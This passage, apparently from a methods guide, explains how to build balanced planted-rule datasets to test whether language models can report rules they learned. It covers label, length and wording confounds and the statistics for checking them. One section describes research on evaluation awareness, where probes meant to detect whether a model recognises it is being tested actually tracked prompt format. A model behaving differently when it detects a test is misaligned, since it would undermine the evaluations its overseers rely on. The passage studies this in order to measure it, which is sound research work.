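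Schwartz and Stanovsky also warn against balancing too much. If every combination of words, up to the length of a whole text, is equally common with each label, there is nothing left to learn. They doubt that a good intermediate level of balancing exists for general language tasks, where nobody can say exactly which correlations are legitimate. A planted-rule dataset is an easier case because the experimenter has chosen the one property that should predict the label.

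A model's answers can depend on sentiment even when the experimenter has balanced sentiment exactly across the grid. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) describes a case where the label and a second variable are independent, but a feature of the input depends on both. As an illustration, suppose the word "money" appears in 60% of the reviews that state a price, are negative, or both, and in 20% of the rest. A model that answers A whenever "money" appears is right 60% of the time. It also answers A for 60% of negative reviews and only 40% of positive ones, although the correct share is 50% for both. More balancing of sentiment wouldn't help, and the experimenter would have to control the word itself.

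### Balance within each part of the dataset

A variable can be balanced over the whole dataset and still predict the label within a part of it. Phua (2026) deliberately creates this situation in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*. Phua's model is a small neural network that takes a table of true-or-false features with a label for each row and outputs a logical rule, such as "fever and cough". Phua trained it on artificial tables of 24 to 48 rows. Each table had its own random rule and three added irrelevant features.

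In the first half of the rows, each irrelevant feature is true for 30% of the positive examples and 70% of the negative ones. In the second half, the percentages are the other way round. Over the whole table, the feature is therefore equally common with both labels:

½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5

Phua calls the two halves environments and shuffles the rows to hide the boundary between them from the model. A feature in the real rule predicts the label throughout the table, while an irrelevant one does so in only one half. This is meant to teach the model to reject irrelevant features.

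It's hard to tell how well this worked. Phua later added up to 32 distracting features to the tables, some of which agreed with the label 90% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 92%. But a model that relied on those features could also score that well, since a single one gives 90% and a combination could give more. Accuracy also stayed above 92% when the distractors carried no information, which is more convincing evidence. Phua also tested the model with parts of its training objective removed, but did not report a version trained without the irrelevant features, so their contribution is unknown.

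The same pattern can easily arise by accident. Suppose two writers produce 480 reviews each, half of them long, and 168 of the first writer's 240 long reviews state a price, but only 72 of the second writer's do. In total, 240 of the 480 long reviews state a price, so length looks balanced. But in a prompt that uses only the first writer's reviews, "long means A" is right about 70% of the time. Shuffling the two batches together doesn't fully solve this if a model can recognise the writers by style, because length and style together still predict the label. The writer is one more nuisance variable, and the simplest remedy is for each writer to fill every cell equally.

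The training set, the test set and every prompt need to be balanced in the same way. *BiasICL* (2025), a study of models that label images, separately measures the effect of how common a label is among all the examples in a prompt and the effect of how common it is within each demographic group. A prompt of 32 reviews can't include all 48 cells, but it can still meet the joint condition exactly if the experimenter picks 16 of the 24 combinations of topic, sentiment and length at random and takes one A and one B from each.

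### Equal labels in every prompt

Picking reviews in pairs also keeps the label counts equal. Eight reviews drawn at random from the balanced collection would include four of each label only about 27% of the time. About 7% of the time, at least seven would have the same label.

Unequal label counts can greatly reduce accuracy on the less common label. In one task from *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), six models had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When all eight examples in the prompt were labelled "cat", no model labelled more than 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. Qwen3-8B scored 86% on these descriptions when the labels were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight examples said "cat", and 0% when all eight did. Liu tested only descriptions with the underrepresented label, so accuracy over both labels would have been higher. The models were also small, with at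 most 8 billion parameters, and were not instruction-tuned. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that larger and instruction-tuned models favoured the more common label less. But balancing the labels takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to rely on a model to resist the imbalance.

The order of the examples also matters, because models can favour labels near the end of a prompt, a tendency that *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) calls recency label bias. A regular order doesn't solve the problem, because if the examples alternate between A and B, a model can predict the next label without reading the next review.

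Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, found that models exploit such patterns. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions using random words for both questions and options, and chose the "correct" answers at random, so chance accuracy was 25%. They then moved the correct answer to the same letter in the test question and the five examples before it. Some models scored above 95%, and GPT-OSS's reasoning explicitly referred to the earlier answers. When they replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell to nearly 25%, though others still scored around 50%. The experimenter should therefore reshuffle the examples for every prompt and choose the test review's label independently of them.

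### Choosing and swapping the label words

A model can favour a particular label word even when all the labels are equally common. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured this preference in 12 open models on questions with equally common answers. The models favoured "No" on yes-or-no questions and "1" when the choices were 0, 1 and 2. The preferences were generally weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models.

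Bhatt and Ivanova corrected for this by measuring each label's average log-probability on 100 balanced questions and subtracting it from the model's later scores. In one case, accuracy rose from 59% to about 88%. But a correction for one model, dataset or prompt format usually didn't work well for another, and only 10% to 22% of transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit. An experimenter therefore has to measure a model's bias toward A or B with the same model, reviews and prompt as in the experiment.

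Meaningful label words can also interfere with learning from the examples, as Si and colleagues found. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight reviews with reversed sentiment labels, so that positive reviews had the label NEG. The model followed the reversed labels on only about half of new reviews. The instruction probably contributed to this, because it still asked for the sentiment of the review and so contradicted the examples.

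Bare letters are better but may not be perfectly neutral, since A is also a good grade and might suggest a positive review. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another bias, which arises when labels differ in their number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The experimenter should choose label words of equal token length and swap them between runs, so that A means "states a price" in half of the runs and B does in the other half.

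Swapping also gives the experimenter a way to measure the preference. If a model sorts a review consistently, its letter changes when the labels swap. If it answers A both times, it has put the same review in opposite groups. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out the arithmetic for multiple-choice questions whose options move from letter to letter, and the same arithmetic applies to swapped labels. They call the share of questions on which the chosen option changes the flip rate. With two letters, their result reduces to:

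share of A's overall − 0.5 = flip rate × (share of A's among flipped reviews − 0.5)

Two models can both answer A 56% of the time over the two runs but flip at different rates. In an illustrative case, one flips on 20% of the reviews and answers A on 80% of those, which puts its share of A answers 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.06 above one half. The other flips on 40% and answers A on 65% of those, which gives the same excess, 0.40 × (0.65 − 0.50) = 0.06. The first model has a strong preference that affects few reviews, while the second sorts reviews much less reliably. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that less accurate models flipped far more often, while the imbalance between letters among the flipped answers mainly reflected a preference for certain letters. A high flip rate is therefore a sign that the model hasn't learned the rule well, and averaging over the two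 runs would hide it.

Swapping labels in a prompt takes almost no effort. Swapping them in fine-tuning data means training a second model, which may learn a different rule by chance, so the experimenter needs several models for each label assignment.

### Rules that are rarely true

Some planted rules make equal label counts hard to achieve. If a rule requires L independent conditions, and each holds for half of the texts, the rule is true for only 2⁻ᴸ of the texts. Phua's artificial tables have this property, so their proportion of positive labels varies with the rule.

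With L = 3, one review in eight would satisfy the rule "states a price, mentions delivery and names the shop". That would give 120 A's and 840 B's, so a model that always answered B would be right 87.5% of the time. If "or" joined the conditions, seven in eight reviews would be A's, and a model that always answered A would be right equally often.

The obvious remedy is to write 480 A's and 480 B's, but then the choice of B's matters. Every A states a price. If the B's are spread evenly over the other seven combinations of the three conditions, 3/7 of them also state a price. A model that ignored delivery and the shop would be right on all the A's and on 4/7 of the B's:

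(480 + 274) / 960 ≈ 79%

It helps to write only B's that fail exactly one condition, with 160 for each condition. Whether a review states a price then predicts its label correctly for 640 of the 960 reviews (67%), and no other choice of B's gets all three conditions below 67%. Each condition of an "and" rule always carries some information about the label. Experimenters who plant such a rule should therefore expect reports that name only part of it, and should test whether the model's labels also follow only that part.

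### How crossing changed a published result

To test whether language models can tell a test from ordinary use, researchers have trained probes on models' internal activity to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. The probes did well, but benchmark questions often follow a fixed layout, such as multiple choice, and chat messages seldom do. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied purpose and format independently to find out which the probes were detecting.

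Devbunova filled the four cells from different sources. The tests in benchmark format were questions from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The casual tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogue exercises. The ordinary requests in casual format came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The ordinary requests in benchmark format were ShareGPT requests that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as benchmark questions.

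The benchmark questions were originally longer than the chat messages, with medians of 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and matched each bin with the same number of chat messages of similar length, which gave 1,076 of each. The rewriting also introduced a leak, because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included an answer to the question, for example in a field marked "Answer:". A probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when the answers were included and 94–95% when they were removed. The leak therefore hid part of the effect of format, presumably because real benchmark questions don't come with their answers filled in.

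Devbunova trained one set of probes in the usual way, on benchmark questions and chat messages only, and another on all four cells. This is how often they classified prompts as tests at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
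| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe tracked format almost perfectly. It classified nearly every rewritten request as a test and missed every test in casual format. Results at other layers were similar. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in an academic tone but left the format alone, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so tone wasn't responsible.

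The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% is strong evidence that crossing can stop a classifier from relying on format, but weaker evidence that the new probe detects tests. Devbunova notes that the study covers one model and only linear probes, and that some cells are stand-ins for what they represent. Crossing removes only the confounds that the experimenter crosses, and the source of the prompts remains one. All the ordinary requests come from ShareGPT and none of the tests do, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT. The 7.2% comes from held-out prompts in the same pool, which would not expose this. The length matching also covered only the benchmark questions and the original chat messages, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

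Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four-cell dataset to test what models say about the prompts instead of probing their internal activity. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary request, where 0.5 is chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed dataset, and the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. Several models had evidently been judging by format. But the dataset itself may explain some of the low scores. The first line of a dialogue exercise looks like ordinary conversation, so a model that labels it that way isn't clearly wrong.

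The wording around the texts can matter as much as the texts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Each pair was used to build a probe for each of four models of different sizes. With one pair, the probe's score rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94). With another, which differed only in how it described ordinary use, the score fell (−0.82). Four models are few for a correlation, but in two other model families the score also rose with size for some pairs and fell for others. For the review experiment, this means using several versions of the instructions and of the final question, each used equally often with both assignments of the letters.

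Noël also found that a simple classifier could separate the tests from the ordinary requests in a widely used dataset almost perfectly by their words (AUROC 0.993), while length alone gave only 0.595. Matching length would have left that dataset nearly as easy to separate.

### Natural texts or random words

An experimenter can avoid much of this work by using strings of unrelated words, as Sherburn and colleagues mostly did. Such strings have hardly any topic or sentiment to balance, and a program can generate thousands of them with exactly the right counts. They don't protect against patterns in the labels, as Nowak and colleagues' random-word questions show. They also limit the experimenter to simple rules, such as which words occur and where, so a label can depend on whether "$40" appears but not on whether that was the price of a pair of boots.

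*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants code words in ordinary medical notes. One note about a minor sunburn contains the word "saffron", and the prompt instructs the model to treat any note with that word as urgent. An experimenter could use such a word as the hidden attribute. Because the word can go into any note, the experimenter can easily make it independent of topic, sentiment and length. But an out-of-place word is conspicuous, so a model may find and report it more easily than a natural attribute.

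Code words don't remove every ambiguity either. The models in that benchmark had the rule in their prompt, and those with at least 3 billion parameters generally followed it. But they handled only about 30% of the notes correctly when a longer word such as "velvetwood" replaced the code word "velvet". If the rule had been hidden, both "contains the word velvet" and "contains the letters v-e-l-v-e-t" would have fitted the examples.

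Random words are a good way to test whether a model can report any learned rule at all. If it can't report "contains the word 'lizard'", the experimenter can skip the 48 cells for now. But success on random words is little evidence that a model would report having learned to flatter or lie to people, because those habits need meaningful text. To study them, the experimenter has to use natural language and balance the dataset.

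## Matching length and wording

The 48-cell grid sorts reviews into short, medium and long, but within the long band, reviews labeled A could still average 90 words and those labeled B 70. Wording is harder to control, because a review contains dozens of different words and any of them might be more common with one label. Some must be, because a review that states a price has to use words for it.

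### How small a difference in length matters

*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* filled prompts with 16 examples, using the longest available texts for one label and the shortest for the other, then tested models on texts sorted into six length groups. The models did worse on texts whose length didn't match the examples with the same label. This effect generally began at about eight examples, and on one dataset an average length difference of about three tokens between the labels was enough to produce it.

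That dataset has short, simple sentences, so three tokens matter more there than in a 60-word review. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. But the larger models in one family weren't consistently better at ignoring length, so relying on a bigger model to ignore a 20-word gap would be risky.

### Matching by bands

The usual remedy is histogram matching, which gives both labels the same distribution of lengths:

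1. Count the length of every review.
2. Divide the range of lengths into bands.
3. Count the A's and B's in each band.
4. In each band, keep every review with the rarer label and a random draw of equally many with the other label.

If band b contains A_b reviews labelled A and B_b labelled B, the number of reviews kept is

2 × Σ min(A_b, B_b)

Using only two length bands, divided at 50 words, gives 2 × (24 + 24) = 96 of the 960 raw reviews, as in the previous section.

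Two bands are also too few. Suppose the raw reviews have these lengths (illustrative counts):

| Words | A (states a price) | B (no price) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 4 | 256 |
| 26–50 | 20 | 200 |
| 51–75 | 176 | 20 |
| Over 75 | 280 | 4 |

Most of the long B's are only just over 50 words, while most of the long A's are over 75. A random draw of 24 long A's would include about 15 with more than 75 words, compared with 4 of the 24 long B's. The same thing happens in reverse among the short reviews. A model that answered A for 26–50 words and for over 75, and B otherwise, would still be right about 71% of the time. Matching within all four bands removes this pattern and, in this case, costs nothing extra:

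2 × (4 + 20 + 20 + 4) = 96

Narrowing the bands starts to reduce the number of usable reviews when some bands contain only one label. Nabi (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Fixed Directions* when comparing how a small model represents maths problems and trivia questions. In the first version of the dataset, length alone identified the type of question about 96.5% of the time. Pairing each maths problem with a trivia question of nearly the same length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched in bands of 10 tokens, which produced 400 examples from a pool of 97,477.

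Length still identified the type of question 65% of the time in the final 400. One likely reason is that maths problems are usually longer, so they would tend to fall near the top of each length band and trivia questions near the bottom. The 200 maths problems were also probably an unusual selection from the nearly 8,000 available, since most maths problems are longer than a trivia question. An experimenter who matches by discarding examples should read the ones that are left, since the 24 short reviews with a price, for example, might nearly all be angry one-liners.

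Another method is to pair texts whose lengths match within some tolerance. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, paired each human answer with an AI answer whose word count was within 20%. Length can still be a confound under this rule. If every human answer had 100 words and every AI answer 115, all the pairs would qualify, but length would separate the two groups perfectly. Requiring the AI answer to be the longer text in half of the pairs would help.

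There is no correct band width, so the experimenter should try several and see whether the result changes. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) runs this check on how often a language model preferred one system's answers to another's. In computer science, the first system won 57.4% of all comparisons, but only 50.0% when the answers differed by at most 200 characters and 44.8% when they differed by at most 50, so its advantage may have come mostly from length. In materials science, it won between 54.8% and 58.9% at every width.

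### Counting tokens as well as words

A price such as "$1,299.99" is one word but six to nine tokens, depending on how the model's tokenizer splits digits. If the experimenter matches only word counts, the reviews labeled A will therefore tend to have more tokens. The simplest solution is to match token counts, then check that the word counts also agree and replace a few reviews if they don't. The token counts have to come from the tokenizer of the model in the experiment, so the experimenter should repeat the check before using the same reviews with another model.

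### Writing new reviews

The experimenter would need to collect about 9,600 reviews to end up with 960 matched ones after discarding the rest. It would take much less work to write 216 short reviews with a price and 216 long ones without, then keep 240 reviews in each of the four cells.

But this can bring the confound back. In the resulting dataset, 90% of the short A's and long B's are new, while all the long A's and short B's are old. If a model can tell new reviews from old ones by their style, it can label new short reviews A, new long ones B, old long ones A and old short ones B. It would then be right about

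(216 + 216 + 240 + 240) / 960 = 912 / 960 = 95%

of the reviews, exactly as often as the length rule was before. It is therefore safer to use the same mix of old and new reviews in every cell, or to write all 960 to a planned length.

### Fillers of equal length

Even when the A's and B's have the same total length, stating a price leaves the A's less room for everything else. "I paid $40 for these" uses five words that a B can spend on other content. The experimenter can give the B's a filler, a statement of about the same length that isn't a price, such as "I wore these 40 times". Using the same numbers in both also prevents a model from labelling reviews by whether they contain a digit. The dollar sign usually counts as its own token, so some fillers need an extra word.

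Filler can also leak the label. If every B includes how many times the reviewer wore the product and no A does, the model can learn that difference instead of the hidden attribute. Using many kinds of filler, such as sizes, delivery times and weeks of use, makes each kind rarer, but each still indicates B, so the A's need filler too.

Suppose every review contains m statements. In a B, all m are fillers of different kinds. In an A, one is the price and the other m − 1 are fillers. If all kinds of filler are equally likely, then among reviews with a particular kind of filler,

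P(A | filler) = (m − 1) / (2m − 1)

This is 0 when m = 1, 1/3 when m = 2 and 4/9 when m = 5. It approaches one half but never reaches it, because the price always replaces another statement. Two or three statements are probably enough for short reviews, since five would make them sound like product specifications. The price should also appear in different positions, so that a model can't identify the A's from how a review ends.

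### Reporting the difference that remains

Readers of the experiment need to know how well the matching worked. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, recommends the standardised difference, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / √((s_A² + s_B²) / 2)

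Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two groups. If the A's average 63 tokens and the B's 60, and both groups have a standard deviation of 20, then d = 3/20 = 0.15. The unit cancels, so the experimenter can compare d for tokens, words and sentences.

Some medical researchers treat d = 0.1 as the limit for acceptable balance, but Austin notes that there is no consensus and that the limit should probably depend on how much the variable matters. At d = 0.1, the best cutoff on a bell-shaped variable would identify the label correctly about 52% of the time.

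Length can predict the label even when the averages are equal. If every A has about 50 words, while half of the B's have 20 and half have 80, d is zero, but length alone predicts every label. Austin therefore also recommends comparing the spread and shape of the two distributions. A histogram of lengths for each label is usually the quickest way to do this.

In small samples, d often exceeds 0.1 by chance. If lengths aren't matched, the standard deviation of d is about √(2/n) for n texts per label, which is 0.065 for 480 reviews per label and 0.35 for a prompt with 16 per label. If review lengths have a standard deviation of 20 tokens, a d of 0.35 means the two labels' mean lengths differ by 7 tokens.

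In *Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small*, patient samples at sites with 4,000 patients or fewer always failed the 0.1 rule, so the researchers counted only differences that were significantly larger than 0.1. That is reasonable for testing whether a method balances patients in general. But a language model learns from the particular reviews it is given, and it can use a 7-token gap just as easily if the gap arose by chance.

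### Why a non-significant difference doesn't prove balance

Experimenters often test whether two sets of texts differ in length, find p > 0.05 and call the sets matched. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, surveyed 86 articles in *Brain & Language* that reported known properties of their materials or participants. Of these, 58 used significance tests on those properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as evidence of matching.

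Sassenhagen and Alday object that the test is for a difference between the larger populations behind the two sets, when the relevant difference is between the sets themselves. The experimenter has already measured every text and knows exactly how much the sets differ. The test also doesn't show whether that difference is large enough to affect the result.

A significance test for a difference in length can lead an experimenter to accept the worse of two datasets and reject the better one. Suppose 20 A's average 60 words and 20 B's average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The difference isn't significant (p ≈ 0.12), but a cutoff at 55 words would label about 60% of the items correctly. Now suppose there are 4,800 of each, with the same standard deviation, and the averages differ by one word. This difference is significant (p ≈ 0.01), but the best cutoff would label only about 51% correctly.

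Discarding texts makes the problem worse. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics*, which covers 894 medical articles, warns that balance may only appear to improve after matching because the smaller sample gives the test less power. In the review example, a standardised difference of 0.2 would be significant with 480 reviews per label (p ≈ 0.002). If the experimenter discarded 90% of the reviews at random, the difference would typically stay at 0.2 but no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.33).

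Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching on nuisance variables as closely as is practical, reporting their averages, spreads and standardised differences, and including them in the final statistical analysis. For the reviews, the analysis would predict the model's labels from length and price together.

### Kinds of lexical overlap

Matching examples by length does little to remove differences in wording. In Nabi's 400 length-matched examples, a simple classifier that used only vocabulary still identified the type of question 96% of the time. "Lexical overlap" can refer to several problems, and each needs its own control.

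Reviews with the same label may share words such as "refund" or "worth". Hiring more writers averages out their personal habits but not the habits they share. Gardner and colleagues suggest giving writers randomly chosen words to include. The experimenter could ask for "refund" and "Tuesday" in one A review and one B review with the same topic, sentiment and length, then use different words for the next pair.

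Some experiments put two texts in one input, such as a product listing and a review of the product. If the listing gives the price, reviews that repeat it will share more words with the listing. The experimenter can control for this overlap in the same way as length, by measuring the share of the review's words that also occur in the listing and including equal numbers of A's and B's in each band of overlap.

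Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, studied the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They formed one group of sentence pairs in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words also occurred in the first and another in which fewer than 20% did, and balanced the labels within each group. A model trained only on the high-overlap group still did poorly on the low-overlap group, although overlap did not predict the labels in training. The two groups seem to require different skills, so the training data should include both.

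A test review may also resemble one of the examples in the prompt. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, put an exact copy of the test text among the examples, sometimes with the wrong label. On customer reviews, GPT-J gave the copy's label 91% of the time when that label was correct and 74% when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94% and 82%. These are old models, and exact copies are an extreme case, but *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a related effect. Models trained with examples similar to each target copied labels blindly more often than models trained with a mix of similar and dissimilar examples.

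A model could correctly label the test review "My $40 boots leaked within a week" by copying the label of a similar example, such as "My $45 boots leaked after a week". Including an A and a B from the same combination of topic, sentiment and length, as the previous section recommended, gives most test reviews a similar example with each label. The experimenter can then delete the price phrases and fillers, find the most similar example for each test review and check that its label matches the test review's only about half the time.

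A direct test for copying is to include an example that shares most of its words with the test review but has the other label, as *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) does. For the boots review, that example could be "My boots leaked within a week and ruined a $40 rug", which is labeled B because it doesn't say what the boots cost. Lyu and colleagues reduced copying partly by using synonyms of the label words in the examples, which isn't possible when the labels are single letters.

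The words in the text can also bias a model toward a label word. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that, in one case, random words from a hate speech dataset led a model to favour the label "hate" with a probability of 0.95. Using the letters A and B as labels avoids most of this bias. To check for the rest, the experimenter can shuffle the words of the reviews and see whether the model prefers one letter when the text no longer makes sense.

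When the model chooses its report from a list, the options can also share words with the reviews. Several of the wrong options should therefore use the vocabulary of the correct one. If the correct option is "A reviews say what the product cost", the others might include "A reviews say the product was not worth the cost" and "A reviews say what the repairs cost". A model can then identify the correct option if it has learned the rule, but not by matching words.

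### How biased writing changes the odds of a word

Gardner and colleagues' formula for biased collection, which the first section applied to negative reviews, works equally well for single words. Suppose "worth" would naturally be equally common in A's and B's, but the writers associate it with prices and reject a fraction r of the B's that contain it. The share of A's among the remaining reviews with "worth" is then

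P(A | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

Rearranging this gives r = 2 − 1/P. If 62% of the reviews with "worth" are A's, the bias is as strong as if the writers had rejected about 39% of the B's that contained it. Writers can produce this bias without intending to, for example by deciding that "worth" doesn't suit a review without a price.

### Testing single words

To find such words, Gardner and colleagues test whether each word's share of one label is higher than chance would explain. If a word occurs in n reviews, p is the share of those with the label A, and p₀ is the expected share, then

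z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For a word that occurs in 100 reviews, 62 of them A's,

z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4

For a single word, a z of 2.4 would be significant at the 1% level, where the threshold is about 2.3. But if the experimenter tests 5,000 words, around 50 could exceed that threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words. With 5,000 words, the threshold rises to about 4.6, so a word with z = 2.4 counts as balanced.

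Anyone who implements the test from their paper should be careful with one formula. The variance of an observed proportion is p(1 − p)/n. With p = 1/(2 − r), this becomes

(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

The paper instead gives the variance as the square of (1 − r)/(2 − r)², divided by n, which appears to be a slip. The formula for z is correct, so the slip doesn't affect the paper's test. But at r = 0 the printed variance gives a standard deviation of 0.025 for 100 reviews instead of 0.05. An experimenter who used that variance would get z = 4.8 for the same word and flag it.

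The corrected test misses a lot of bias in a dataset of 960 reviews. If a word occurs in 100 reviews, about 73 of them have to be labeled A before the test flags it. A word that occurs in only 18 reviews passes even if all 18 are labeled A, which gives z = 4.2. In a dataset 100 times as large with the same bias, the word whose reviews are 62% A would occur in 10,000 reviews and have a z of 24.

In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied the test to about 5,000 statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible. The two labels were not equally common, so the researchers set p₀ to each label's share of the whole dataset. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, and they concluded that the dataset had relatively few artifacts. This is encouraging, but the test would have flagged fewer words in a small dataset than in a large one with the same biases, and they ignored words that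 occurred fewer than 20 times.

Mild biases can matter if the words are common. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single words as input. In SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs with three labels, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z for that label than for those with the lowest. Many of the highest-z words were ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", whose frequencies differed only slightly between labels. In a much smaller dataset, the difference was about 2 points. Single words are an unnatural input, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

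For a dataset of 960 reviews, it makes more sense to use the test to choose which words to look at. The experimenter can use the uncorrected threshold of 2.3 in both directions and read the hundred or so words that exceed it. Most will be there by chance, but someone who sees "refund" and "worth" near the top will know what to fix. The word with 62% A's could help a model slightly even if its imbalance arose by chance, just as a chance difference in length could. Alone, it would raise accuracy over the whole dataset only from 50% to about 51%, but many such words together can reveal much more about the label, so the later section on simple classifiers tests them jointly.

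### Words that express the attribute and words that leak it

The words with the highest z will probably be "paid", "cost" and "$". The experimenter shouldn't treat them like "refund". Joshi and colleagues call a feature necessary to the extent that changing it would change the correct label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to a text would produce the label.

"Refund" is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a review that states a price still does so without the word. It is a leak, and the experimenter can balance or remove it. The "$40" in "I paid $40 for these" is necessary, because the review no longer states a price without it. But it isn't sufficient, because adding "saved me $40 on socks" to a review doesn't state what the boots cost. The experimenter should keep words like this and make sure they also occur in B's.

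Joshi and colleagues found that the effect of balancing a feature depends on whether the feature matters to the correct label. They added two exclamation marks to some sentence pairs, mostly ones with a particular label, and trained a model on the result. After they balanced the exclamation marks, it became much harder to tell from the model's internal activity whether a text contained them. Balancing word overlap, which often does matter to the correct label in that task, did not make it harder to detect. So if a probe can still detect dollar signs in a model trained on balanced reviews, that doesn't show that the model labels by dollar signs, because it may need them to recognise prices.

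### Breaking up the proxies

If every price in the dataset has a dollar sign and no other text does, then "states a price" and "contains a dollar sign" give the same label for every review. No test on similar reviews can show which of the two the model learned. The experimenter has to write some A's without the proxy and some B's with it:

| Proxy | A without the proxy | B with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
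| Contains a dollar sign | "Forty euros, and they leak" | "Ruined a $200 carpet" |
| Contains a digit | "Twenty dollars well spent" | "Broke after 3 weeks" |
| Contains "paid" or "cost" | "A steal at $25" | "I paid no attention to the manual" |
| Mentions money | Impossible | "Not worth the money" |

Suppose the raw reviews have a dollar sign in 456 of the 480 A's and 12 of the 480 B's. The proxy then gives the right label for (456 + 468)/960 = 96% of them. If the experimenter rewrites the reviews so that 300 A's and 180 B's have a dollar sign, the proxy is right for (300 + 300)/960 = 62.5%. The experimenter could go further, to 240 of each, but half of the B's would need a dollar amount that isn't the product's price, and the reviews might sound contrived. The rewritten dataset already has 360 conflict items, 180 of each label, and in the feature-strength study the number of such items mattered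 more than their share.

Money is a harder case because every review that states a price also mentions money, so only B's can separate the rule "states a price" from "mentions money". If half of the B's complain about value or mention a discount without giving a price, "mentions money" is right about all 480 A's and the 240 B's that don't mention money, or 75% of the reviews. If all the B's mention money, its accuracy falls to 50%. A rule narrower than the planted one, such as "states a price in dollars", has the opposite problem. No B can satisfy it, so the experimenter needs A's with prices in other currencies.

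An experimenter who wants to claim that a model learned about prices shouldn't rely on it to use the meaning rather than the symbol. It might, just as the GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested relied on sentiment rather than punctuation. But a price is much less conspicuous than a review's sentiment, and the small model in the feature-strength study readily learned from a single planted word.

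### How far Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection applies

Schwartz and Stanovsky think that balancing datasets is bound to fail, for the two reasons given in the previous section. Too little balancing leaves word pairs that give away the label, and too much leaves nothing to learn. They illustrate the second point with a rule on two binary digits, where the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither digit alone predicts the label, so the dataset is already balanced for single features. Balancing pairs as well would mean adding every pair again with the opposite label, which would erase the rule.

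Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to a series of benchmarks whose creators removed examples that existing models found easy. Larger models soon did well on these benchmarks too. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scores rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that stronger models find subtler correlations, but the scores alone can't show that, since a model that understood the questions better would also improve.

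The first half of the objection does apply to the reviews. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 12.5 million pairs, and most occur too rarely in 960 reviews to test. If "boots" and "Tuesday" happen to occur together only in A's, the experimenter will probably never notice. Longer combinations are even more numerous. The experimenter can balance the properties on a list and search for the most damaging of the others, but can't rule out that some combination of words reveals the label.

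Removing too much is less of a worry here, because an experimenter who planted "states a price" can decide case by case which word combinations should count as evidence. Anything that could change without changing whether the review states a price is a candidate for balancing, but "paid" followed by an amount and a product is not, because that phrase states a price.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth learning. A model should assume that people are happy to receive a gift unless the text suggests otherwise, and a perfectly balanced dataset would not teach it that. But a planted-rule dataset isn't supposed to teach a model about the world. Balancing 960 reviews also probably won't remove what the model has already learned, such as that people who mention a price are often complaining, and this can still affect its labels and its report.

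The objection is strongest for attributes without a clear boundary. If the planted attribute is flattery, people may disagree about whether "Great question!" is flattery or only tends to accompany it. An experimenter who treats the phrase as a leak will put it in both classes, and a reader who considers it flattery will then see half of the supposedly neutral texts as flattering. To check for this, the experimenter can show several readers the texts with and without the phrase and ask whether the label should change. If they disagree, the experimenter should leave the phrase out of both classes or define the attribute more narrowly before writing more texts.

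## Writing matched versions of each text

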